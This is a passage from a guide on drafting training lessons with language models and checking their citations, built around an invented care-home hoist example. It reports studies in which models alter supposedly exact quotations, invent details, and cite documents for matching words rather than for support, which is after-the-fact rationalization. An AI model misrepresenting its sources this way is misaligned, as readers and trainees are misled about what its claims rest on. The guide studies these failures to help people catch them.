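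The extraction prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) is a useful example. It forbids paraphrase, requires complete sentences to preserve context, and has the model return an empty list if a document contains nothing relevant. Without that option, a model may return the closest passage it can find.

But asking for exact quotations doesn't guarantee them. In *EVis+*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a research tool in which GPT-5 Mini extracts findings from papers along with the passages that support them. They compared all 1,338 "quotations" with the papers, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and hyphens. Only 24% were exact, while 42% were close to the original, 27% were paraphrases, and 7% had no good match. Attribution was more reliable, as 95% of the passages that software could find came from the paper the tool had credited. A simple text search can catch inexact quotations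 before drafting begins.

A claim table can also be incomplete. *CAGE* (2026) presents a system that maps evidence to the answer before writing. The system improved citations on three datasets, but the map lost supporting evidence in 15% of cases, and the writing step is unlikely to recover what the map leaves out. An editor should therefore compare the table with the lesson's objectives before the model drafts from it.

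### What an exact quotation proves

Some model interfaces, including Anthropic's, can return a citation as a location in a document. For a text file, this might be "hoist manual, characters 20,415 to 20,468". Software copies the words from that location, so the model can't alter them, and a reader can go straight to the passage.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
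| Prompt for exact quotations | Nothing | The model changes or invents the wording |
| Text search for each quotation | The words are in the file | They don't support the claim |
| Interface that returns character positions | The words are at that place in the file | They don't support the claim, or the file changes and the positions no longer match |
| Constrained decoding | The model copies its quotation from the source | It copies an irrelevant passage, or can't produce a valid answer |
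| Claim table with matched quotations | Every planned claim has a real passage behind it | The table lacks a claim, or the finished sentence goes beyond its row |

Constrained decoding can leave questions unanswered. When the model's output broke the rules, Yeginbergen and colleagues gave it three more attempts. If those also failed, it replied that it could not answer from the documents. On ASQA, the retries failed about 40% of the time.

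None of these methods tests whether the passage means what the lesson claims. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) scores how many of a model's quotations occur word for word in a report, but treats that score only as evidence of where the words came from.

### One paragraph from table to prose

The care home needs a paragraph on using the north wing's hoist. This is the invented claim table:

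| Claim | Exact quotation | Source | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north wing has a Model A hoist | "North wing: Model A hoist" | Handbook, p. 7 | Quotation |
| The maximum load is 150 kg, including the sling | "Model A: maximum load including sling 150 kg" | Manual, p. 12 | Quotation |
| The resident must weigh less than 150 kg | Same as above | Manual, p. 12 | Inference |
| One carer may operate the hoist if the resident can sit unaided | "A single carer may operate the hoist if the resident can sit unaided" | Manual, p. 18 | Quotation |
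| Staff should check slings regularly | "Check slings at regular intervals for wear and damage" | Manual, p. 31 | Compression |

A model might turn these rows into the following draft:

> The north wing's hoist can lift residents weighing up to 150 kg (manual, p. 12). One carer can operate it (manual, p. 18), and staff should check the slings every 14 days (manual, p. 31).

Every page number is right and every quotation in the table is real, but every claim in the draft contains an error. The draft applies the 150 kg load limit to the resident's weight alone, although the sling counts toward it too. It leaves out the condition for working alone and includes a made-up interval for checking slings. It also omits the handbook, the only source that places this hoist in the north wing.

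Calibration instructions in the prompt would make some of these errors less likely. The editor can catch the rest by reading each sentence beside its row, which leads to this version:

> The north wing has a Model A hoist (handbook, p. 7). Its maximum load is 150 kg including the sling, so the resident must weigh less than that (manual, p. 12). One carer may operate the hoist if the resident can sit unaided (manual, p. 18). Check the slings regularly for wear and damage (manual, p. 31).

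Trainees will want to know how often "regularly" means and what to do if a resident can't sit unaided. The table has no row for either question. The editor should check the manual or ask the manufacturer rather than ask a model to make the paragraph more helpful, because the model may fill both gaps from its training.

### A drafting system with a built-in check

*TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a system that writes science exam questions for 13- and 14-year-olds in Bangladesh. The system retrieves passages from one national textbook and generates no questions if the passages cover too little of the topic. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini writes the questions, and a verification step called SAVER scores each one against the passages and flags weak ones for the teacher.

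The system scored 0.96 for faithfulness, compared with 0.68 for plain retrieval and 0.79 for the same system without SAVER. The score comes from RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. As in the test of the university tutor, faithfulness is the share of statements that the retrieved passages support.

If a set of questions contained 25 statements, a score of 0.68 would mean the passages supported 17 of them, and 0.96 would mean 24. The judge checks statements only against the retrieved passages, so a question can score 1 even if the system failed to retrieve an important exception elsewhere in the textbook. Multiple-choice questions are also awkward to score this way, because three of the four options are wrong on purpose.

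The drop to 0.79 is hard to explain, because SAVER flags questions but never changes or removes them, so taking it away should leave the text unchanged. Yet the teachers' average fluency rating also fell, from 4.6 to 4.25 out of 5, and so did a score for retrieval, which happens before SAVER runs. The two versions were probably scored on different questions. If the full system's score left out flagged questions, SAVER raised the score by selecting better questions, which is useful only if a teacher acts on the flags.

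Faria and colleagues also built the system they were evaluating, chose the competing systems and set them up. The results may still be right, but developers usually know how to get the best from their own system and spend less time tuning the alternatives. Three teachers did rate the questions without knowing which version had produced them, and they strongly preferred the full system. The researchers acknowledge that three raters are too few for firm conclusions.

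The large gain over plain retrieval is a good reason to try a system that can decline to write and checks its own drafts. The gain is weaker evidence about how well such a system would write lessons, because exam questions are short and this system never had to merge sources.

### Rewriting a lesson for other readers

After approving a lesson, a training department may want a simpler version, a translation and a set of slides, each of which requires another rewrite.

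Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well 19 models preserve documents through repeated edits. They asked a model to make a change, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then to reverse it in a new session. A perfect model would restore the original. Software compared the contents with the original, such as the ingredients and quantities in a recipe, and ignored harmless differences in order or format. They repeated this ten times per document, for 20 edits in total, using documents from 52 fields.

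The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) scored 94 to 97% after two edits and 72 to 81% after 20. The average loss was 25% for these three and about 50% for all 19 models. These are similarity scores, so a 25% loss doesn't mean a quarter of the sentences were wrong.

About 80% of the total loss came from occasional severe failures, round trips that lost at least 10 points. Even among the three best models, 38 to 55% of runs had at least one such failure. A few clean rewrites are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean. The best models also tended to alter content more than delete it, and a reader is less likely to notice a changed number than a missing section.

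After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but 60% on those ten times as long. Removing unrelated files from the model's input raised its score from 72% to 78%. Giving it tools for running code and editing files lowered its score by three points. Tasks that involved splitting and merging documents were among the hardest, which is a concern for anyone turning a lesson into slides.

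*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a May 2026 Microsoft Research follow-up by the same researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test. The tools were basic, nobody checked the work between edits, and commercial systems can add checks that reduce the damage. Newer models have since appeared. The test used only reversible edits, but a simpler lesson leaves out details on purpose, so the percentages can't predict how much a lesson will lose.

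Errors tend to persist once introduced. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), researchers planted a wrong name in messages that models passed along a chain. The wrong name survived three more handovers in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the message format, and the correct name survived about as often. Nothing else in the message showed which name was right, so the later models had no way to correct it.

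It's therefore safer to make each version directly from the approved lesson and its claim table than from another version. Suppose the care home simplifies its lesson, translates the simple version into Polish, and makes slides from the translation. If the first step drops "if the resident can sit unaided", staff will read in all three versions that one carer is always enough. Making each version separately would confine that mistake to the simple one. If the home needs a simplified lesson in Polish, someone should check the simple text before the model translates it.

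Working on one short section at a time, without unrelated files, should also help. Software can compare the numbers and units in each version with those in the original. It can't easily tell whether a condition is still there after the text is simplified or translated, so the editor should mark in the claim table which conditions every version must keep.

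## Checking each claim against its source

A lesson written from a careful claim table can still contain errors, because a sentence may go beyond what its row supports, or a later rewrite may change its meaning. The usual safeguard is to break the text into claims and compare each one with the cited passage. Software can do much of this work, but an editor needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

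### From sentence to verdict

The check has five steps:

1. *Split the text into claims.* "Check the slings regularly and replace any that are worn" contains two.
2. *Restore the context.* "It can lift 150 kg" becomes "The north wing's Model A hoist can lift 150 kg".
3. *Find the cited passage*, and read the text around it.
4. *Decide how much of the claim the passage supports.* With full support, the passage backs every detail. With partial support, it backs some details, while others are missing or contradicted. With no support, it backs none.
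5. *Record the reason* in a few words, so that someone else can check the verdict.

Splitting sentences into claims can introduce errors. If software cuts "One carer may operate the hoist if the resident can sit unaided" at the "if", the first half becomes a dangerous claim that was never in the lesson. Good tools seem to avoid most such errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) presents a tool called Claimify, and 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the original text. Claimify also identifies sentences that have several plausible meanings even in context. An editor should rewrite these because learners can't tell which meaning is intended.

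Missing context can make a claim impossible to check. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation" in the standard tests for automatic checkers, with nothing to show what "this" meant. They discarded about 42% of their examples because the statement was ambiguous or could not be checked by itself. Some sentences need no source. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as factual claims can penalize a text unfairly. A lesson may invent a resident called Mrs. Khan, but its advice on how to lift her still needs a source.

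Here are the results for four claims in the care-home lesson:

| Claim, with context restored | Cited passage | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north wing has a Model A hoist | Handbook, p. 7: "North wing: Model A hoist" | Full | Same fact |
| One carer may operate the Model A hoist | Manual, p. 18: "A single carer may operate the hoist if the resident can sit unaided" | Partial | Condition missing |
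| Staff should check slings every 14 days | Manual, p. 31: "Check slings at regular intervals for wear and damage" | Partial | No interval in the manual |
| The Model A hoist has a load limit of 150 kg | Brochure, p. 2: "Hoist weight: 150 kg" | None | The figure is the weight of the hoist |

The last claim needs a new citation but can keep its figure, because the manual does give a limit of 150 kg. *CompareDR* judges citations separately from facts, so evidence from a different source can't make up for a bad citation. Its instructions would suit a lesson checker too. The judge has to identify the passages it used, note the limits of what they support, and ignore its own memory. It must not count a failed download as a contradiction, or a difference between two results from different operating conditions as one.

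### What a script can settle

An ordinary script can check whether a quotation appears in the source and on the stated page, whether a figure and its unit appear in the passage, and whether a reference exists in a database. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), text matching resolved 94.1% of the fields in model-written references without a judge model. In a sample of the remaining fields, the judge model's verdict matched a person's 80.4% of the time. Some of the differences were about conventions, such as whether a preprint's identifier counts as a match for the published article's.

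Scripts usually have to allow small differences, such as in capitalization or typographic symbols. Some also accept an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, which is riskier because the omitted words may contain a condition. Having a person check those quotations would be sensible.

A script can detect when a figure is missing from the source, but not when the lesson misinterprets it. For example, it would find "150 kg" in the brochure and pass the citation even if the lesson misstated what that weight refers to.

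In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions based on four medical guidelines, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. A script checked whether the quotations were exact, and a judge model checked whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

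Nearly all of Claude's claims that lacked full support had partial support. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. When the researchers had the judge search the rest of the text Claude had read, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1%. This figure may be generous, because the same judge found the extra evidence and decided that it was enough. Even so, partial support is often a sign that the quotation is too short, so an editor should search the rest of the source before changing the sentence.

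### Entailment models and judge models

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes some understanding of language, and two main kinds of software can do it. An *entailment model* is usually a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, and returns a score. A judge model costs more to run, but it can read longer passages and explain its verdict.

In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of checker on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had labeled. They measured how often a checker scored the better-supported of two pairs higher, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. The best entailment model was right 92.6% of the time when comparing full support with none, 82.3% for full against partial, and 73.9% for partial against none.

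It mistakenly gave a very low score to a passage about allowing athletes "the same drugs", apparently because it didn't connect the phrase with performance-enhancing drugs. It also mistakenly gave a middling score to a passage on carpal tunnel syndrome that was on the right subject but didn't mention the treatments in the statement. Most of the entailment models could read only about 400 words at once, so the researchers had to split the pages, which can separate a rule from its exception.

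The judge model in that study, GPT-3.5, did little better than guessing. Judge models have since improved enough to become the usual choice.

### How accurate the checkers are

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, combined seven sets of labeled examples. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task scored only about 80% on macro-F1, which averages a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims. Of the more than 300 GPT-3.5 errors the researchers examined, over 66% came from missing a fine detail or failing to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the people who labeled the examples had seen the whole web page, while the model had seen only an extract.

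By 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 88.7% on a cleaned set of examples, the best result of any checker in the tests by Seo, Han and colleagues. Its prompt included nine worked examples, an addition that helped 12 of the 13 models. A training department could easily write similar worked examples using claims from its own lessons.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) later ran a harder test in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They gave eight judge models 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report on 25 topics, ranging from beekeeping to black holes. They had introduced 19 kinds of error into about 60% of the claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite.

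The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest alterations, such as a mix of true and false details, and nearly 100% of those with reversed meanings. They did much worse on supported claims, wrongly rejecting 18% to 47% of them. Their F1 scores for recognizing supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

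The rates of wrong rejection are rough, because only about 115 of the pairs had support. That number is surprisingly low. The researchers left around 40% of the claims unaltered, but only 18% of the pairs passed, so many unaltered claims must have failed. The test also covers only one report, with planted errors that may be easier to spot than those a model makes naturally.

Still, the result matters for audits of cited reports. Onweller and colleagues found support for only 39 to 77% of citations, using the method that Leung and colleagues later built on. If the earlier judge was equally strict, the true rates were higher.

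Other 2026 studies found closer agreement between judges and people. Many report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared their judge with two of the researchers on 70 cases and got kappas of 0.81 and 0.86, about the same as the two researchers' agreement with each other. Seo, Jeong and colleagues got 0.79 to 0.88 for the judge they used to find unsuitable and distorted citations. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of citations in Chinese legal reports, gives a kappa of 0.82.

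Judges can also be too lenient. In the 2024 tests by Li, Yue and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly accepted claims more often than it wrongly rejected them on all seven sets of examples when it didn't reason step by step before giving its verdict. By contrast, in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), out of 102 claims, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that a human annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

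Whether the mistakes are mostly missed errors or good claims wrongly flagged therefore seems to depend on the judge, its instructions and the material. Before relying on a checker, a training department should label a sample of its own claims by hand, including some known errors. It should then count separately how many errors the checker catches and how many good claims it flags, because a single accuracy score combines the two.

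### When people disagree about the right answer

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but some are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues ran four models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They picked out the examples where at least one model disagreed with the human label and gave reasoning that three further judges considered sound. This left 344 examples, which the researchers reviewed themselves. The model was wrong in only 68, the original label was wrong in 117, and the example was ambiguous in 159.

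At least 6.7% of the labels were wrong and 9.1% of the examples had no clear answer. Even a perfect checker would have been marked wrong on the mislabeled examples. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, o1's score without worked examples rose from 72.7% to 85.4%, and a small specialized checker fell from second to fifth among nine.

The cleaned scores may be slightly too high. The method could find a wrong label only if one of the four models disputed it, so mistakes that the models shared with the annotators stayed in. The researchers also caution against applying their error rates to the full benchmarks, because they worked from a filtered sample.

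One ambiguous example required the reader to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In others, the source gave only part of a person's name, or the claim rounded 1000.3 to 1000. Two of the strongest models agreed with each other on 85% of the clear examples and 69% of the ambiguous ones.

Partial support is especially hard to judge. *AuthTrace* (2026), which scored answers from 0 to 3, found that a judge model and a person disagreed mainly about the two middle scores. In the study by Leung and colleagues, six judge models proposed the labels and a person settled the disputes. On the 115 disputed verdicts about factual support, individual judge models matched the person's decision 43 to 67% of the time.

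Someone checking a lesson can change the text, which benchmark builders can't do. If two careful readers can't agree on whether the manual supports a sentence, the editor can move the sentence closer to the manual's wording.

### What the flags mean for a lesson of 200 claims

Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. The care-home lesson has 30 unsupported claims and 170 supported ones. The checker flags 24 unsupported claims and 17 supported ones, so about 59% of its 41 flags are correct. It passes the other 159 claims, 6 of which are unsupported.

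The same checker gives different results when errors are more or less common:

| Bad claims among 200 | Bad claims flagged | Good claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Bad claims among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 14 | 77% | 12 of 138 (8.7%) |
| 30 | 24 | 17 | 59% | 6 of 159 (3.8%) |
| 10 | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2 of 173 (1.2%) |

With 10 bad claims, seven in ten flags are false alarms. An editor who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a real error too, so checking takes more patience as the drafting improves. A second run of the same checker will probably miss the same errors as the first.

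The choice of judge can change the workload a lot. Scores published by Leung and colleagues imply that GPT-5.4-mini caught about 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B caught about 98% and wrongly flagged 47%. On the care-home lesson, GPT-5.4-mini would raise about 57 flags and miss 4 unsupported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B would raise about 109 flags and miss 1.

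Seo, Han and colleagues needed about four minutes to review each of their difficult examples. At that pace, reviewing 41 flagged claims would take under three hours, 109 would take over seven, and all 200 claims would take more than 13. For a lesson on lifting people safely, the stricter judge may be worth the extra time. A sensible compromise is to have a person read every claim that could cause injury, flagged or not, and only the flagged claims among the rest.

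### Whether the checker shares the writer's mistakes

If the model that wrote the lesson changed "regular intervals" to "every 14 days" because that interval is common elsewhere, a second model checking the lesson may miss the error for the same reason. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions, and found that models share many mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

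Those models answered multiple-choice questions from memory, whereas checkers are given the source, so their errors may overlap less. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in grading, where language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge from another vendor.

A related worry is that models favor their own writing. In 2023, *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at checking answers from Microsoft's Bing, but warned that GPT-4 had also written those answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest that much of the apparent favoritism is poor judgment on hard questions. They replaced a judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured whether the judge still preferred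 the replacement. With this control, about half of the earlier findings of bias were no longer statistically significant, though some bias remained.

Direct evidence on using a different model as the checker is encouraging but hard to interpret. *PROVE* (2026), which concerns questions about medical images, found that checking by another model (0.821, where 0.5 is guessing) beat self-checking (0.726) for every model that answered. But the other model was GPT-5.4, which scored 0.801 even when checking its own answers, while the rest scored about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the gain may come from using a better checker rather than a different one.

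A second model is still worth using because it costs little to run, but it will probably miss some of the same bad claims as the first. If each checker misses 20% of the 30 bad claims and their misses are unrelated, about one bad claim gets past both. If they miss exactly the same claims, six do. The true number is probably somewhere in between, and the second checker will also add false alarms.

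### What claim-by-claim checking can't find

Two claims can each be fully supported by their sources and still contradict each other. For example, one page of the lesson might cite the manual to say that a single carer can operate the hoist, while a later page cites the handbook to say that two carers are required at all times. The trainee wouldn't know which to follow. Finding such contradictions means comparing claims with each other. A lesson with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, so it helps to group the claims by subject first.

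Checking each claim against its source doesn't catch omissions. If the lesson never explains how to lower a resident when the hoist loses power, there is no claim to check. To find omissions, the editor has to start from the learning objectives and the conditions marked in the claim table and look for each one in the lesson.

Emphasis can mislead in the same way. The lesson might make only correct claims but spend a page on the study in which injuries fell and half a sentence on the two that found no change. A method such as SmoothScore, which tests main conclusions against opposing evidence, can catch some of these cases. Even when a cited source supports a claim, the model may not have used that source, and checking whether it did requires a separate test.

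The check also marks errors copied from a source, such as the handbook's misprinted limit of 250 kg, as fully supported. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that a fully supported medical claim can still be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe, for instance because the guideline is out of date.

### Looking for errors in the textbooks themselves

To find a source's own errors, you have to check it against something else. *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for published textbooks. It divides a book into chapters and sends each one to specialized agents. One checks factual claims, using web search for subjects such as history, and another looks for technical errors. A judge model then removes likely false alarms, and a person reviews what is left.

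The tool reported 56 technical errors in a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook for upper-secondary schools. An expert confirmed 35 of them (62.5%), considered 13 debatable and rejected 8. One confirmed error was a definition of a perfect number as one whose prime divisors add up to their product. A perfect number is actually one that equals the sum of its proper divisors, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. A lesson drafted from this textbook could repeat the wrong definition and still cite its source accurately.

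All 18 of the tool's findings about programming syntax were correct, but only 8 of its 18 findings about contradictions were. Excluding the syntax findings, the expert confirmed 17 of 38, or 45%. The tool's confidence ratings were a weak guide to whether a finding was correct. They averaged 0.62 for correct findings and 0.43 for incorrect ones, and the two groups overlapped a lot.

In a 131-page history and social sciences textbook, the tool produced 72 findings, including 49 about grammar and only 5 about factual errors. It flagged the book's garbled names for the Nobel laureates Banting and Macleod. No expert has validated these findings as a set, so they don't show how accurate the tool is in history.

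The researchers also haven't measured how many errors the tool misses. Its judge model can discard a real error, and the reviewer never sees what it discarded, so a short list of findings is poor evidence that a textbook is sound. If a more authoritative document exists, comparing the text with it is likely to work better. The care home would find its misprint more reliably by checking the handbook's figures against the manufacturer's manual than by asking a model whether 250 kg looks right.

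## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

If a model writes "150 kg" from its training and the prompt requires a citation, the easiest passage to cite is one that contains "150 kg". Checking the claim against that passage can't show where the number came from, so researchers change the model's input and see what happens to the output.

### Planting words in the wrong document

The best-known experiment of this kind tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to write cited answers. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, gave it 1,444 real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then did the following:

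1. Take a short phrase that the model had cited, such as a name.
2. Add the phrase to the end of a document where it doesn't belong.
3. Ask the question again with the altered document among the sources.
4. See whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two documents. After the researchers added his name to an article about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer and cited that article along with the same two documents.

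| Document that received the phrase | Tests | New answer repeated the phrase | Model cited the altered document for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The researchers report that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the highest of three rates at which the model was misled by a planted phrase, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. It also leaves out the tests in which the new answer didn't repeat the phrase. Counting all 702 tests in that row, the rate is 39%.

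The figure also doesn't measure how often answers came from training, since the model may well have found Carl Weathers's name in the two documents it continued to cite. The experiment does show that matching words can lead a model to cite a document that doesn't support the claim. Command-R+ also cited an average of three documents per statement, so adding one more wasn't unusual.

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents alone could have supplied the answers. For the 273 cases behind the 57%, the model reproduced its statement 57 times (21%) from the altered document alone and 111 times (41%) from the documents it had originally cited. The gap suggests that most of the altered documents didn't contain the claim. But 41% is low for documents that supposedly gave the model its answer, which suggests that its output was unstable. This instability may explain some of the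 changes in citation, and the experiment had no comparison run to rule that out.

### A repeat with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added the missing comparison. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 500 questions from each of four datasets, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They copied four words from each cited sentence into a passage the model had not cited for it. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

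The model cited the passages containing the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of tests on the three Wikipedia datasets, and in 2.9% on the one drawn from other web pages. Without those words, it almost never cited the same passages for the same claims, so the words caused the citations.

These rates are far below 57%, probably in part because the rules were stricter. Command-R+ could add the altered document to its list, but Qwen had to replace a good citation with a bad one. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every test, including those in which the planted words didn't reappear. The two studies therefore can't show which model cites more faithfully.

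The researchers ran the same test on three search agents that other groups had trained from this Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably more faithful, and one was slightly worse. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The result is plausible because the reward never depended on which passage the agent cited.

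The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it in the flagged cases could therefore count as following instructions, but they haven't checked by hand how often that reading fits.

Both models date from 2024, so the rate for a current commercial tool is unknown. A training department shouldn't quote 57% or 14% as the error rate of its own tool. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, notes that other researchers have found after-the-fact rationalization even in frontier models. But that finding is about the reasoning models give for their answers and may not apply to citations.

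### What triggers a citation inside a model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for what causes it to cite a document. They asked it each of a set of simple questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told it to cite the document only for information taken from it. They then copied internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

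Many components contributed to the decision. An early step seemed to depend on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question was about Uganda's capital, the model in effect marked the second "Uganda" as a match. Changing the activation at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", had less influence than the researchers expected.

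Adjusting components of the model also changed its citations with little effect on its answers. A 20% boost to the components that promoted citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected accuracy. Weakening the components that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.

This suggests that whether a model cites a passage can be separate from whether its answer came from that passage. It isn't proof, because van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, and answering and citing may share components. The irrelevant documents were also mostly random facts, so a matching name was usually a good sign that a document was relevant. A harder test would use a document with the right name and the wrong fact. The hoist brochure is one example, since it names the Model A but gives "150 kg" as the hoist's weight,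 not its load limit. If larger models use the same shortcut, they could easily cite the brochure for the load limit.

### Measuring what each passage contributed

*Context attribution* sets the model's own citations aside and estimates which of the passages it received caused a particular sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in five steps:

1. Split the sources into passages, usually single sentences.
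2. Remove a random selection, giving each passage a 50% chance of staying.
3. Have the model calculate how probable the original sentence is, given what remains. It scores the existing sentence and writes nothing new.
4. Repeat with other random selections, 32 times or more.
5. Fit a formula that predicts the probability from the passages present. The weight of each passage in the formula is its score.

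The formula adds up contributions, and a sum could easily go above 100% or below zero. To avoid this, it predicts the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which can take any value:

log-odds of the sentence = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each *v* is 1 if that passage is present and 0 if it isn't, each *w* is a passage's score, and *b* is the value left when all the passages are removed.

Suppose the sentence is "The Model A hoist has a load limit of 150 kg" and the model received three passages: the manual's line giving the limit, the handbook's line placing a Model A in the north wing, and a sentence from an injury study. With only three passages, you can try all eight combinations. The numbers are invented.

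| Manual | Handbook | Study | Probability of the sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 88% | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 88% | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 73% | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 73% | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 12% | −2 |
| No | Yes | No | 12% | −2 |
| No | No | Yes | 4.7% | −3 |
| No | No | No | 4.7% | −3 |

The average log-odds are 1.5 with the manual and −2.5 without it, so the manual scores 4. The same calculation gives the handbook a score of 1, perhaps because it mentions the Model A, and the study a score of 0. The model clearly used the manual. If the sentence's probability had stayed at 88% with all three passages removed, every score would have been close to 0, and the model would probably have learned the number in training.

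A lesson's sources contain too many sentences to try every combination. ContextCite needs few trials because it assumes that each generated sentence depends on only a handful of passages, and its fitting method sets most of the other scores to zero. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring passages and measured how far the probability of the sentence fell. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat several simpler methods, such as picking the passages most similar in wording. The researchers tested mainly small models, but a more limited test on a 70-billion-parameter model also went well. In a separate test, ContextCite ranked a malicious instruction hidden in the sources as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

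A high score means that a passage influenced the sentence, but the passage may not support what the sentence says. If the model misreads the brochure, the brochure will still score high, which helps an editor find the cause of the error. A low score can also mislead. Suppose the lesson gives the limit and continues, "So the resident must weigh less than that." The model can derive the second sentence from the first, so the manual may score low for the second sentence even though both depend on the manual.

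### Cheaper methods

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computing as generating the original answer, although one set of trials covers every sentence in the answer. It also needs a model that can report the probability of a given text. Open models can do this, but many commercial interfaces don't offer this feature.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that uses the model's internal attention weights to reduce the computation required. AT2 learns from removal trials which of the model's attention components predict the effect of removing a passage. Simply averaging the attention weights is unreliable, and did poorly for one of the two models in the main test.

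AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from running separate removal trials for every answer. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 trials each, or 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run. Since ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, AT2 uses less computation overall, including training, after roughly 2,000 answers. A company that generates lessons all day would reach that number quickly, but a care home probably never would.

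*SelfCite* (2025) uses removal tests to train the writing model, rewarding it for citations that score well when software removes parts of the source text. The extra computation then happens during training or, in another version, when generating several candidate citations and keeping the best.

### When two sources contain the same fact

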